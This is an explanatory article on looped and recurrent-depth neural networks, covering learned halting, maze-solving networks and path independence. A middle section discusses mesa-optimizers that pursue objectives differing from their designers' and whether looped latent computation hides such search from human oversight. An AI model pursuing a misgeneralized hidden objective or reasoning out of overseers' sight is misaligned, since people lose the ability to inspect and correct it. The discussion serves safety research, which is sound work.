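# Looped and recurrent-depth neural networks: more computation at inference, and its effect on learned search and on oversight

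## What it means to run the same layers again

A looped neural network, or recurrent-depth network, applies the same block of layers to its internal state several times before it produces an output. Most neural networks pass data through each layer only once. Repeating the layers lets a network do more computation on an input without adding parameters or writing any text. Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, traces the modern form of the idea to the Universal Transformer of 2018. The idea drew wide attention in September 2026, when the news magazine The Information reported that OpenAI had used it in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had not confirmed the report when Raschka wrote.

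### Layers, latent states and the forward pass

A layer is a function that takes in a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by tables of learned numbers, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the resulting vector to the next layer. The learned numbers are the network's parameters, or weights, which training gradually adjusts to reduce the network's error on examples. The vectors passed between layers make up the latent state.

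Today's language models are nearly all transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, write out the steps of one formally. The model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector that also encodes its position. Every layer then does two things. Its attention part lets each position collect information from other positions (in a language model, only from earlier ones), and its feed-forward part transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts compute an update δ and add it to what is already there:

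h′ = h + δ

After the last layer, a table of weights turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks the next token from those scores. The computation from input to scores is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, the model appends each new token to the text and runs another forward pass.

Each layer processes all positions at the same time, so a step that depends on the result of an earlier step must happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps one forward pass can contain, and looping raises that limit.

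### The loop

A looped network encodes the input x, repeats one function, and decodes:

h(0) = a starting state
h(t+1) = f(h(t), x), for T loops
output = decode(h(T))

The function f is a block of one or more layers, and using the same weights at several depths is called weight tying. At every loop, the block receives its own last result and the original input x. Supplying x again each time is called input injection. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built a language model of this form in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has a few ordinary layers before the loop to encode the text and a few after it to decode, and its latent state starts as random noise. Other designs omit input injection, set h(0) to the encoded input, and rely on the state to preserve whatever later loops will need.

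Effective depth is the number of layers the data pass through in sequence, counting each repeat. A block of L layers run T times has an effective depth of L × T. Geiping and colleagues trained a model with eight layers, of which the middle four loop, so at 32 loops its effective depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132.

Running the same layers again, instead of adding new ones, saves only weight storage. Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an openly released model that runs 22 layers twice. It stores roughly half the layer weights of a 44-layer model, but each token still requires as much arithmetic as it would with 44 layers. The cache of attention data from earlier tokens is also as large as a 44-layer model's, because the second pass produces different vectors.

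In one sense, a looped network is just a deep network with repeated weights. As van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) explain in *Going in circles is the way forward*, anyone can "unroll" a recurrent network that runs for a finite time into an ordinary deep one by laying its steps end to end and copying the weights. But unlike the unrolled copy, whose length is fixed, the looped network can run for longer on a hard input. Tying the weights also restricts what training can find, because the block must use the same weights on every loop.

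### Three ways to add serial computation

Engineers can let a model take more dependent steps by adding more distinct layers. But this fixes the number of steps when they design the model, and every added layer takes up memory.

A language model can also do more computation by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate text it produces for itself before its answer. Each token adds another forward pass that can build on the earlier ones. The amount of computation is then flexible, and people can read the steps. The drawback is that each step has to pass on its result through a chosen token, which can carry much less information than a vector of thousands of numbers.

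The remaining option is to run more loops, which Geiping and colleagues present as a third axis for scaling, compatible with the other two. The amount of computation is flexible here too, but the intermediate results stay in latent states. Making the layers wider is a poor substitute for any of the three options because width adds parallel work. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, depth only needs to grow with the logarithm of the input's length for problems such as deciding whether two points in a network of links are connected. The number of written steps would have to grow faster than the logarithm, and width faster than any polynomial.

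Looping in depth also differs from carrying a latent state across tokens, although writers use "latent reasoning" for both. A looped transformer recomputes the state at every position on each loop, before it emits the next token. The other method, which *Depth-Linked Residual Tokens for Multimodal Retrieval and Generation* (2026) compares with looping, feeds the final vector at the last position back as the next input, in place of a word, so each added step of computation lengthens the sequence.

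### A target five edges away

In this example, a looped network checks whether any path leads from S to T in a row of six nodes, S–A–B–C–D–T. Its latent state holds one bit per node, which is 1 if the node has been reached from S and 0 if it has not been reached so far. At the start, only S has a 1. The shared block applies the breadth-first search rule from *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (Veličković, Ying and colleagues, 2019): a node gets a 1 if it already had one or if a neighbour has one.

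| After loop | S | A | B | C | D | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A network with three layers, each applying this rule once, stops at the row for loop 3. T's bit is 0 there with or without the edge between D and T, so a decoder that reads that bit gives the same answer for both graphs and is wrong about one of them. A looped network can run two more loops and get it right. A sixth loop would change nothing because the state has reached a fixed point, which suggests a simple halting rule of stopping when the state stops changing. The example also shows what input injection is for, because the rule uses the list of edges on every loop.

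This rule advances one edge per loop, but faster rules exist. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) proves that a one-layer looped transformer can determine whether one node can reach another in 1 + ⌈log₂ D⌉ loops, where D is the distance to cover. That is four loops for five edges and eleven for a thousand. The model joins known paths end to end, so their length can double with each loop. This requires the state to track which nodes each node can reach, which takes far more than one bit per node. The proof also assumes an idealized on/off threshold in place of the normalization real transformers use.

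No such trick eliminates the need for depth. Merrill and Sabharwal note that, under standard conjectures in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed depth cannot decide connectivity for graphs of every size. It can do so for graphs of limited size, and they calculate that 32 layers are enough for up to 128 nodes. The three-layer network's failure therefore should not suggest that ordinary deep models will fail on problems of moderate length.

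### What trained networks do with their loops

The table shows a rule written by hand. Veličković and colleagues trained networks to carry it out on graphs of 20 nodes, with a training signal for every intermediate step. On graphs of 100 nodes, their best network, which took the maximum over neighbours, got 99.80% of the final reachability bits right. A version that took the average instead got 21.40%, so repetition alone did not guarantee a rule that works on larger graphs.

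Results from looped networks are more telling when training doesn't supervise the intermediate steps. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave small transformers the shuffled edges of a 16-node cycle and trained them to name the node a given number of hops from a starting node, with no training signal for the nodes in between. A four-layer block looped eight times solved the task in all five training runs. Under identical settings, a network with 32 distinct layers, which had the same effective depth and eight times the parameters, failed in all five. It succeeded in four of five at a lower learning rate (the size of each training adjustment). The network with distinct layers could therefore represent a solution, but training found one less easily.

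The researchers then read the latent states with probes, simple classifiers trained here to identify each intermediate node. In most runs the looped network advanced about one hop per loop when it had enough loops, and covered several per loop when it had too few. On four-hop questions, the probes detected no intermediate nodes in the successful untied network until around layer 26 of 32, then detected all of them within five layers. The looped network seems to repeat a procedure that the untied one does not, although the models were tiny and the task artificial.

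The results are less clear in larger models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports evidence for each of two descriptions of a looped language model, "a deeper transformer that happens to reuse weights" and "one programme run repeatedly". A layer's contribution to the final answer depended on when the layer ran, which fits the first description. But when measured from the start of each loop, the loops performed much the same transformation, which fits the second.

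### Policies, search and optimizers

Repeating a procedure does not by itself make a network an optimizer. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, distinguishes direct optimization from amortized policies. In direct optimization, a program works out a fresh answer to each problem it is given. An amortized policy is a direct mapping from input to output, learned in training and used without search. For example, a chess network trained on millions of games can produce a good move directly from the board position. Strong game-playing programs combine the two, using a learned policy to suggest where a search should start.

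Internal search means that the network represents and examines several possibilities before settling on one, as when a chess network works through candidate moves and replies inside a forward pass. Iterative internal optimization means that the network repeatedly improves a candidate answer by some measure of quality. The shortest-path method that Veličković and colleagues also taught their networks is a small example. Each node stores the best distance found so far and replaces it whenever a route through a neighbour is shorter. The reachability rule explores the graph, and computer scientists call it a search, but it isn't iterative optimization because it doesn't rank what it finds.

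*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. Training is an optimizer in this sense, and if it produces a network that is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer. The network's objective is whatever happened to do well in training, which need not be the objective the designers specified. To adapt the paper's example, suppose every door in an agent's training mazes is red. The agent could learn to plan routes to red things, and in a building with blue doors it would plan competently towards the wrong place.

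Hubinger and colleagues argue that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well because a person optimized its design, but the cap itself doesn't optimize anything.

### What would count as evidence

If behaviour cannot settle the question, researchers have to examine the network's internals. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for saying that an agent plans: it forms plans, it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence what it does. Applying these conditions to looped networks and adding the behavioural sign gives four kinds of evidence.

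- Extra loops improve the answers, and harder inputs need more of them.
- The intermediate states hold candidate answers that a probe can read. The probe needs a control, such as the same probe trained on shuffled labels or on the raw input, because otherwise it may be solving the problem itself.
- Something in the network evaluates the candidates. A route might vanish from the state once it runs into a wall, with a longer one taking its place.
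- Altering a candidate inside the network changes the output accordingly. Without this test, a probe may have found information that the network never uses.

Improvement with extra loops is the easiest of these kinds of evidence to measure, but also the weakest. The reachability rule improves with every loop up to the fifth, yet it doesn't evaluate anything. A network that always ran eight loops in training may do badly after four merely because its computation is unfinished. Bush and colleagues make the same point about a game-playing agent that was already known to do better with extra computation. That improvement only partly answered whether the agent planned, since other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour.

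The hop-following networks meet only some of these conditions. Sesodia and colleagues copied the latent state from a run with one starting node into a run with another, and the network finished the copied walk. In two of three training runs, it did so every time when the state was copied after the second loop. The states therefore hold intermediate results that the network uses. But each node on the cycle has only one successor, so there are no rival candidates to evaluate. These networks run an iterative algorithm, but they are not optimizers.

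Two questions about looping remain open. The first is whether it makes it easier for training to produce a network that searches or optimizes internally. Conjecture listed the lack of recurrence in existing networks among the obstacles to a powerful mesa-optimizer forming inside one. The second is whether looping makes such a process harder for people to see. One measure of this is opaque serial depth, which *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) describes as roughly the longest path through a model's computation that avoids any point people can interpret.

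## The Universal Transformer and learned halting

The original 2017 transformer translated well but failed at some much simpler tasks. After training on strings of 40 digits, it could not reliably copy strings of 400. In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) suspected that the cause was its stack of distinct layers, which does not bias training towards procedures that repeat. Their Universal Transformer instead applies a single block repeatedly.

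The Universal Transformer's block consists of attention and a transition function (a small feed-forward network or a convolution), and each loop updates the vectors at all positions in parallel. Earlier recurrent networks processed text one item at a time, so longer texts took more sequential steps. In the Universal Transformer, the number of sequential steps depends only on the number of loops.

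A block with the same weights at every loop has no built-in way to distinguish one loop from another, and attention alone ignores word order. At the start of each loop, the model therefore adds a fixed pattern of sine waves, P, that encodes both the position and the loop number:

A(t) = norm(H(t−1) + P(t) + attention(H(t−1) + P(t)))
H(t) = norm(A(t) + transition(A(t)))

Here H holds one vector per position, and norm rescales each vector. The encoder, which reads the input, has no input injection, so the words enter only through H(0). The decoder, which writes the output, attends to the finished encoding on every loop.

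Dehghani and colleagues show that the Universal Transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard formal model of a general-purpose computer, if the loop count can grow with the input and memory is sufficient.

### Adaptive computation time

A model with a variable loop count needs a halting rule. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, had devised one for networks that read a sequence item by item. His method, ACT, lets the network update its state several times on one item before moving to the next.

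After each loop, a halting unit reads the state and outputs a number between 0 and 1, the halting probability. The network keeps a running sum of these numbers and stops at the first loop where the sum reaches 0.99. (With a threshold of exactly 1, it could never stop after one loop.) The last loop's weight is the remainder, which is whatever the earlier loops have left of 1. Suppose the halting unit outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4:

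| Loop | Halting probability | Running sum | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 (remainder) |

The network stops after the third loop and passes on a weighted average of all three states, 0.2 s₁ + 0.5 s₂ + 0.3 s₃. It averages its outputs in the same way.

Without a penalty for time, training would push the network to loop for as long as possible. Graves therefore defined a ponder cost, equal to the number of loops plus the remainder, and added it to the training loss after multiplying it by a time penalty τ. In this example the ponder cost is 3 + 0.3 = 3.3. Gradient descent can't act on the loop count, which changes only in whole steps, but it can reduce the remainder, which changes smoothly. Raising the second probability from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the remainder to 0.2 and the ponder cost to 3.2. At 0.79, the running sum reaches 0.99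 on the second loop, so the network stops there and the ponder cost falls to 2 + 0.8 = 2.8.

Graves also tried penalizing the expected number of loops, but this did not keep the actual number low. The first halting probability settled just below the threshold and the next ones at zero, so the expected number stayed low while the network ran for many loops. The late states had tiny weights in the average, but they grew so large in magnitude that they dominated it.

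With the ponder cost, ACT worked well on artificial problems. One task was to say whether a 64-element vector contained an odd or even number of ones. A network without ACT got nearly 40% wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a time penalty τ of 0.03 or less, the mean error was below 5%, and in the more successful networks the loop count grew roughly in line with the number of bits to check. ACT did little to improve next-character prediction on Wikipedia text. Graves warned that the results depended heavily on τ, which he had to choose by hand.

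Dehghani and colleagues gave each position in the Universal Transformer its own running sum. When a position halts, the model copies that position's state forward unchanged until every position has halted or the model reaches a set maximum number of loops.

### Results against ordinary transformers

To measure generalization to longer inputs, Dehghani and colleagues trained models on sequences of 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 400. The table gives the share of individual symbols each model got right, then the share of whole sequences. The LSTM was a standard recurrent network at the time.

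| Task | Transformer | LSTM | Universal Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 53% / 3% | 45% / 9% | 91% / 35% |
| Reversal | 13% / 6% | 66% / 11% | 96% / 46% |
| Addition | 7% / 0% | 8% / 0% | 34% / 2% |

These are large gains, but the Universal Transformer still got only 2% of the sums right, far fewer than a model that had learned the procedure for addition would. An earlier looped design, the Neural GPU, scored 100% on all three tasks with a special training curriculum. Dehghani and colleagues started the position signal at random offsets when training the Universal Transformer. They mention random offsets only for their own model, so the offsets may explain part of the gain.

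On bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks about short artificial stories, the ordinary transformer had an average error of 22.1% when trained on all tasks together. The Universal Transformer reached 0.47%, and 0.29% with halting. These figures are from the best of ten runs. With halting, the average error over all ten runs was 1.12%.

The loop count also rose with the difficulty of the question, averaging 2.3 loops per position in tasks that needed one fact from the story, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three. Attention was spread across the story at first and narrowed to the relevant facts over successive loops. These patterns are consistent with an iterative procedure, but they are weak evidence of search. Dehghani and colleagues did not alter the intermediate states to see whether the answer changed, and the results do not show the model comparing candidate answers.

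LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when people need the whole passage to guess it. The measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among.

| Model | Test perplexity | Correct word |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7,321 | 0% |
| LSTM | 5,174 | 0% |
| Universal Transformer, 6 loops | 319 | 17% |
| Universal Transformer, 8 loops | 202 | 18% |
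| Universal Transformer, 9 loops | 239 | 17% |
| Universal Transformer with halting | 142 | 19% |

The halting model averaged 8.2 loops, so its lead over the 8- and 9-loop models did not come simply from running longer. But it named the correct word only slightly more often. The difference between the halting model and the ordinary transformer was much smaller on passages not filtered for difficulty, where their perplexities were 130 and 142.

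On English–German translation, the Universal Transformer scored 28.9 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 28.0 for an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters. It got this score without learned halting, and adding halting made translation slightly worse.

### PonderNet

The loop count in ACT has no usable gradient, so training reduces only the remainder, which gives a biased estimate of how the halting probabilities affect the amount of computation. In *PonderNet*, Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021) aimed to correct this. They also confirmed that ACT was fragile, since only a few of the 20 settings of τ they tried on the odd-or-even task led to a solution, and even those varied widely between training runs.

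PonderNet treats each output of the halting unit as the probability of stopping now, given that the network has not stopped already. With the outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the probability of stopping is

- 0.2 at loop 1
- 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 at loop 2
- 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16 at loop 3

which leaves 0.24 for later loops. The expected number of loops now has an exact gradient.

PonderNet also changes the training loss. ACT averages the predictions from all loops and scores the average, while PonderNet scores each loop's prediction and averages the scores, so any loop at which the network is likely to stop has to produce a good answer by itself. PonderNet also replaces the ponder cost with a penalty for departing from a prior, a preset distribution of stopping times with a chosen mean. At inference, the network decides at random after each loop whether to stop, using the current halting probability.

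Banino and colleagues tested PonderNet and ACT on vectors with more non-zero entries than any in training. PonderNet was almost perfect and used about five loops, nearly twice as many as on easier inputs, while ACT did no better than chance. On bAbI, PonderNet's error was 0.15% and the Universal Transformer's was 0.29%, a gap well within the variation between runs. The difference in computation was clearer, as PonderNet took 1,658 steps to solve the 20 tasks and the Universal Transformer took 10,161.

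### Why large language models kept distinct layers

Developers of large language models did not adopt the design in the following years, most likely because of the compute it requires. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) compared ordinary transformers with recurrent ones that reuse their parameters. The recurrent models did slightly better at the same parameter count, but they needed more compute per parameter. Looping saves weight storage but not arithmetic, so a developer limited by compute rather than memory gets more capacity from distinct layers for the same amount of compute.

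The Universal Transformer's translation result doesn't address this, because the comparison matched parameters but not compute. A single block with as many parameters as a whole stack uses more compute than the stack, because it runs several times.

More recent results are similar. *AdaPonderLM* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares Pythia models on a set of standard benchmarks. A plain model with 1.4 billion parameters averaged 54.1%. A looped version averaged 56.5% with about four times the compute, but a plain model with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 57.3% with only roughly twice the compute. Later work on Ouro, a family of language models that loop up to four times, measured the value of a loop directly.

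### Learned halting since PonderNet

Both halting rules are still in use. *LT2* (2026) uses Graves's running sum with the same 0.99 threshold, and *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) uses PonderNet's probabilities to decide how many times each layer repeats. According to *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026), Geiping and colleagues replaced learned halting with a loop count that was drawn at random during training and set by users afterwards, while Ouro kept a trained exit gate.

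Song and colleagues' AdaPonderLM sets the number of loops separately for each token. After every loop, a small gate network outputs a number between 0 and 1 that scales how much the loop changes the token's vector. If the number falls below 0.0001, the token goes through no more loops, and other tokens attend to the data stored from its last active loop. During training, a penalty pushes the smallest tenth of the gate values towards zero.

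At 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, AdaPonderLM predicted text as well as the same model without halting. It used 3.7 to 3.8 times the plain model's compute, while the version without halting used four times. This saved 5–8%, although Song and colleagues round it to about 10%. Harder-to-predict tokens received more loops. But the designers chose how many gate values to penalize, so the size of the saving may depend more on that setting than on how many loops the tokens needed.

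Larger claimed savings can disappear when the model runs. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with a maximum of eight loops. When they scored only the averaged state, as ACT does, the halting probabilities implied an average of fewer than four loops, but tokens ran for 7.6 to 7.9. A token stops only when the running sum of its halting probabilities reaches 90%, so a token with 18% of its probability on the eighth loop runs all eight, even if its average is 3.7 loops.

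Stopping earlier didn't help, because training hadn't prepared any single state to produce an answer. Decoding the last state instead of the average raised the prediction error by about 0.2 bits per byte, which is most of the gap in error between the smallest and largest models. PonderNet's loss fixed this, but only with a strong prior towards stopping early. The model then ran about three loops per token and beat a model without halting at the same loop count by 0.02 bits per byte.

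Most of that lead disappeared when Wu and colleagues generated 32 sequences together, as servers commonly do. A batch runs until its last token stops, which took 4.4 to 4.7 loops, and a model without halting was almost as good with that many loops. They did not test a scheduler that gives a stopped token's place to a token from another sequence. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) uses a scheduler designed for tokens that stop at different depths. On grade-school mathematics problems, stopping token by token gave higher accuracy than a fixed loop count at every average depth, both for Ouro and for Geiping and colleagues' model. The computation saved in practice still depends on how well the scheduler fills the places of stopped tokens.

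In *RecurTrace*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) train the halting rule on measurements of whether more loops reduce the loss. They freeze a pretrained language model and loop three of its middle layers. An added attention module lets each token read its own states from up to three earlier loops. For each training example, they measure the loss at several depths and label a depth "continue" if any deeper one lowers the loss by more than a set margin. A halting head learns to predict these labels from the latent state, and its decision applies to the whole sequence.

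On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, RecurTrace got 56.9% right with an average of 2.04 loops. The same model got 50.0% with one loop, 54.7% with two and 47.5% with sixteen, so overthinking lowered its accuracy. ACT and PonderNet, attached to the same frozen model, always stopped after one loop at every penalty strength Wang and colleagues tried. They caution that neither method was designed for a frozen model.

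RecurTrace's own head also mostly stopped after one loop until the researchers imposed a minimum of two. It then stopped at two loops on 97.3% of questions. About 65 of the 2,400 questions ran longer, and these accounted for the entire gain over a fixed two loops. Among them, 56 answers changed from wrong to right and three from right to wrong. The head was good at finding the few questions that needed more computation, but most of the improvement over one loop came from the two-loop minimum.

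A learned halting rule can also fail on problems harder than those in training, where extra loops matter most. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, trained a Universal Transformer with ACT to decide whether one node in a graph can reach another. The loop count barely rose as the distance grew, and accuracy fell to chance from eight hops onward. Chen's own looped model has no halting rule, so the user sets the loop count. When run for enough loops, it solved graphs that needed more hops than any in training.

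## Networks trained on small mazes that solve large ones

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) showed the same benefit from extra loops five years before Chen's experiment. It used what later papers call deep-thinking networks and found the benefit on three kinds of puzzle.

The maze-solving networks are convolutional. Each layer uses the same weights at every point of a grid to update the vector there from the vectors right around it, so the network can run on a grid of any size. One layer encodes the puzzle, a block of four layers loops, and three more layers decode the answer. Running the block ten times gives an effective depth of 1 + 4 × 10 + 3 = 44 layers.

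Schwarzschild and colleagues trained separate networks for three tasks:

- Prefix sums. The input is a string of bits, and each output bit is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd, so 1011 becomes 1101. The networks trained on 32-bit strings and faced strings of 40 and 44 bits in the test.
- Mazes. The input is a picture of a maze with a start and a goal, and the output marks the route between them. Training used 50,000 mazes of 9×9 squares, counting walls, and the test used 13×13 mazes.
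- Chess puzzles. The output marks the square a piece should leave and the square it should move to. Training used the 600,000 easiest puzzles from the chess site Lichess, and the test used harder ones.

An answer counted as correct only if every part of it was correct. The networks were trained on finished answers, without any information about the intermediate steps.

### More loops on harder puzzles

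When run for about as many loops as in training, the looped networks did only modestly better than ordinary networks with distinct layers. At an effective depth of 48, they solved 35% of the 40-bit strings, compared with 23% for the ordinary networks. On 13×13 mazes at a depth of 44, the figures were 30% and 23%.

Extra loops made a much larger difference. They raised accuracy on the longer strings above 90%. Maze networks trained with 20 loops solved about half of the 13×13 mazes when run for 20 loops and over 70% when run for 25. The gain on chess was small.

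Looping helped the networks extend what they had learned from easy puzzles, and depth alone doesn't explain the gain. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained ordinary networks with up to 528 layers, and the best result was 53% on 40-bit strings and 27% on 44-bit strings. Ordinary networks could learn the harder puzzles, since they did about as well as the looped ones when trained directly on long strings or large mazes.

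The decoder can read the state after any loop, which shows the network's intermediate outputs. On prefix sums, the network settled the bits in order from the start of the string. On one maze, it had marked two routes leading from one endpoint by the fourth loop, and by the seventh only the correct route remained.

### Overthinking and two repairs

By the ninth loop, a few pixels of that maze were wrong again. Schwarzschild and colleagues limited such errors by taking each answer from the loop at which the network was most confident. This was not enough for puzzles that need hundreds of loops. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022) called this loss of accuracy overthinking and made two changes to prevent it.

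The first is recall, their name for input injection, with an extra layer that combines the puzzle and the state. The 2021 networks lacked recall, so any distortion of the puzzle in their state accumulated from loop to loop.

The second is a training objective, the progressive loss. Training allows at most m loops, here 30, and each step goes as follows:

1. Pick a random number n from 0 to m − 1, and a random number k from 1 to m − n.
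2. Run n loops without recording what is needed to compute gradients.
3. Treat the result as a new starting state, run k more loops and score the answer.
4. Run the network separately for the full m loops and score that answer too.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce (1 − α) × the full-run loss + α × the loss from step 3.

Ordinary training can produce a network that does something useful only on a particular loop, such as the fifth. The progressive loss discourages this because the network has no way to detect how many loops came before the ones being scored, so it has to improve whatever partial answer it receives. Accuracy on 512-bit strings was 97% when n varied randomly and 90% when n was fixed at 0.

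The table shows the effect of each change. As before, the networks trained on 32-bit strings and 9×9 mazes. For chess, they trained on the 600,000 easiest puzzles and were tested on the next 100,000.

| Network | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct layers | 0% | 0% | 61.2% |
| Looped | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| Looped, progressive loss | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
| Looped, recall | 96.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
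| Looped, both | 97.1% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

Recall accounts for most of the improvement on strings and mazes. Adding the progressive loss roughly halved the loops needed for strings, from 466 to 237, and made the maze results more consistent between training runs. On chess, both changes were necessary to keep accuracy from falling as the loops continued. The reported accuracies are peak values, and Bansal and colleagues left out any network that had not reached 99% accuracy on its training puzzles. This excluded about half of the chess networks.

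With 2,000 loops, a network trained on 9×9 mazes solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201×201. Twenty of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464. The paper also shows a solved 801×801 maze, which took 20,000 loops, or 100,004 layers of effective depth. Chess showed no comparable jump. Both changes still helped on much harder chess puzzles, but accuracy seemed to reach a limit that more loops did not raise.

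Bansal and colleagues also tested a loss that, like Graves's ponder cost, penalized running time. Networks trained with this loss solved 94% of 33×33 mazes but none of the 59×59 ones.

### Disturbing the state midway

If a network improves whatever state it receives, it should recover from damage to that state. Bansal and colleagues tested this on 13×13 mazes by adding random noise to the state after the first loop. The networks without recall then solved none of the mazes. The networks with recall and the progressive loss still solved all of them, in an average of 25 loops instead of 22.

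In a harsher test, they let a network work on one maze for 50 loops, then replaced its state with one from a different maze. Recall still supplied the first maze, so the network had a finished answer to the wrong maze. It replaced that answer with the right one in about 29 loops, and again succeeded on every maze. Networks with recall also recovered when the researchers set the whole state to zero or moved the goal two steps closer to the start.

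In the prefix-sum version, the researchers flipped one input bit after the network had finished. The network corrected its output, and it took longer when the flipped bit was near the beginning of the string, where it affects more of the answer.

These tests show that the final answer depends on the puzzle and hardly at all on the state's history. They also complicate one way of looking for internal search, which is to alter a candidate inside the network and see whether the output changes. In a network with recall, later loops may undo the alteration.

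### Path independence and deep equilibrium models

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, gave this property a name and a measure. A looped network is path independent on an input if it ends up with the same long-run behaviour from any starting state. They illustrate the idea with two rules for updating a single number:

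x → x + 1
x → (x + 1) / 2

The result of the first rule depends on the starting number and on how many steps it runs. The second rule approaches 1 whatever the starting number. From 9 it goes to 5, 3, 2 and 1.5, and from −7 it goes to −3, −1, 0 and 0.5. Each extra step brings the second rule's result closer to 1, and Anil and colleagues proposed that looped networks benefit from extra loops for the same reason.

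Researchers measured path independence by running a network on a puzzle from its usual starting state, then running it again on the same puzzle from the final state of a different one. The score is the cosine similarity of the two resulting vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A maze network that scored 0.32 solved 87% of 13×13 mazes, and another that scored 1.00 solved all of them. The researchers then searched for starting states that would make the networks fail. The first network's accuracy fell to zero, while the second still solved every maze.

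This correlation could have another cause, so Anil and colleagues also changed path independence directly in 12 prefix-sum networks. Retraining the networks with random noise as the starting state for half of the examples, or with a random number of loops, raised both the path-independence score and accuracy, including accuracy on longer strings. Adding a penalty for reaching the same state from different starting states lowered both. Geiping and colleagues' language model similarly starts its latent state as random noise.

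Path independence is only useful with input injection. If a network received the puzzle only through its starting state and reached the same result from every starting state, it would give every puzzle the same answer.

If a network settles on one state however it starts, the designer can define its output by that state and do away with the loop count. Deep equilibrium models, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced in 2019, do this. Their latent state is a solution h* of

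h* = f(h*, x)

which is a fixed point of the block f. It can be seen as the limit of a looped network with input injection as the number of loops goes to infinity. The model doesn't have to reach it by looping, because a general-purpose equation solver can look for it directly. Training doesn't have to retrace the loops either. Differentiating the equation gives the effect of the weights w on the solution:

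dh*/dw = (I − ∂f/∂h)⁻¹ ∂f/∂w

Here I is the identity matrix, and both derivatives are taken at h*. The formula involves only the final state, so the computer does not need to store the earlier ones. Inverting the matrix takes a lot of computation, so researchers often approximate the inverse.

The block has exactly one fixed point if it always brings any two states closer together, as x → (x + 1) / 2 does. Most deep equilibrium models have no such restriction, so they may have several fixed points or none. Training often makes them path-independent anyway. Anil and colleagues trained a path-independent model on 9×9 mazes, and it solved all the 25×25 mazes in their test.

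A path-independent network does not have to reach a fixed point. One such maze network ended up repeating a cycle of states and still had 99.98% accuracy.

### Filling dead ends

Good results on larger mazes suggest that the network has learned a procedure, but don't show which one. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about work at the AI safety organisation FAR AI, describes an attempt to identify it. The researcher trained Bansal and colleagues' network on 9×9 mazes, ran it on a 33×33 maze and plotted the output after each of 40 loops. The network appeared to start at the dead ends and work back towards the junctions, marking squares as off the route.

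*Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues) describes the rule as discarding, on each loop, every square that has only one remaining neighbour, unless it is the start or the goal. In the maze below, S is the start, T is the goal and # is a wall.

```
#  D  #  #  #
#  C  #  #  #
S  A  B  T  #
#  #  E  #  #
#  G  F  H  I
```

| Loop | Squares discarded | Squares left |
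|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, G, I | S, A, B, T, C, E, F, H |
| 2 | C, H | S, A, B, T, E, F |
| 3 | F | S, A, B, T, E |
| 4 | E | S, A, B, T |
| 5 | none | S, A, B, T |

F is a junction, so the second loop doesn't remove it even though G is already gone. F still has two neighbours, E and H, and the rule removes it only after both branches beyond it are gone. After the fourth loop only the route is left, and further loops change nothing.

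The rule works on all dead ends at once, so the number of loops depends on the length of the longest dead-end branch, not the length of the route. It never follows a route from S to T. It uses only information from neighbouring squares, which suits a convolutional network. The trained network has several layers per loop and may clear more than one square of a dead end in each loop.

### Mazes with more than one route

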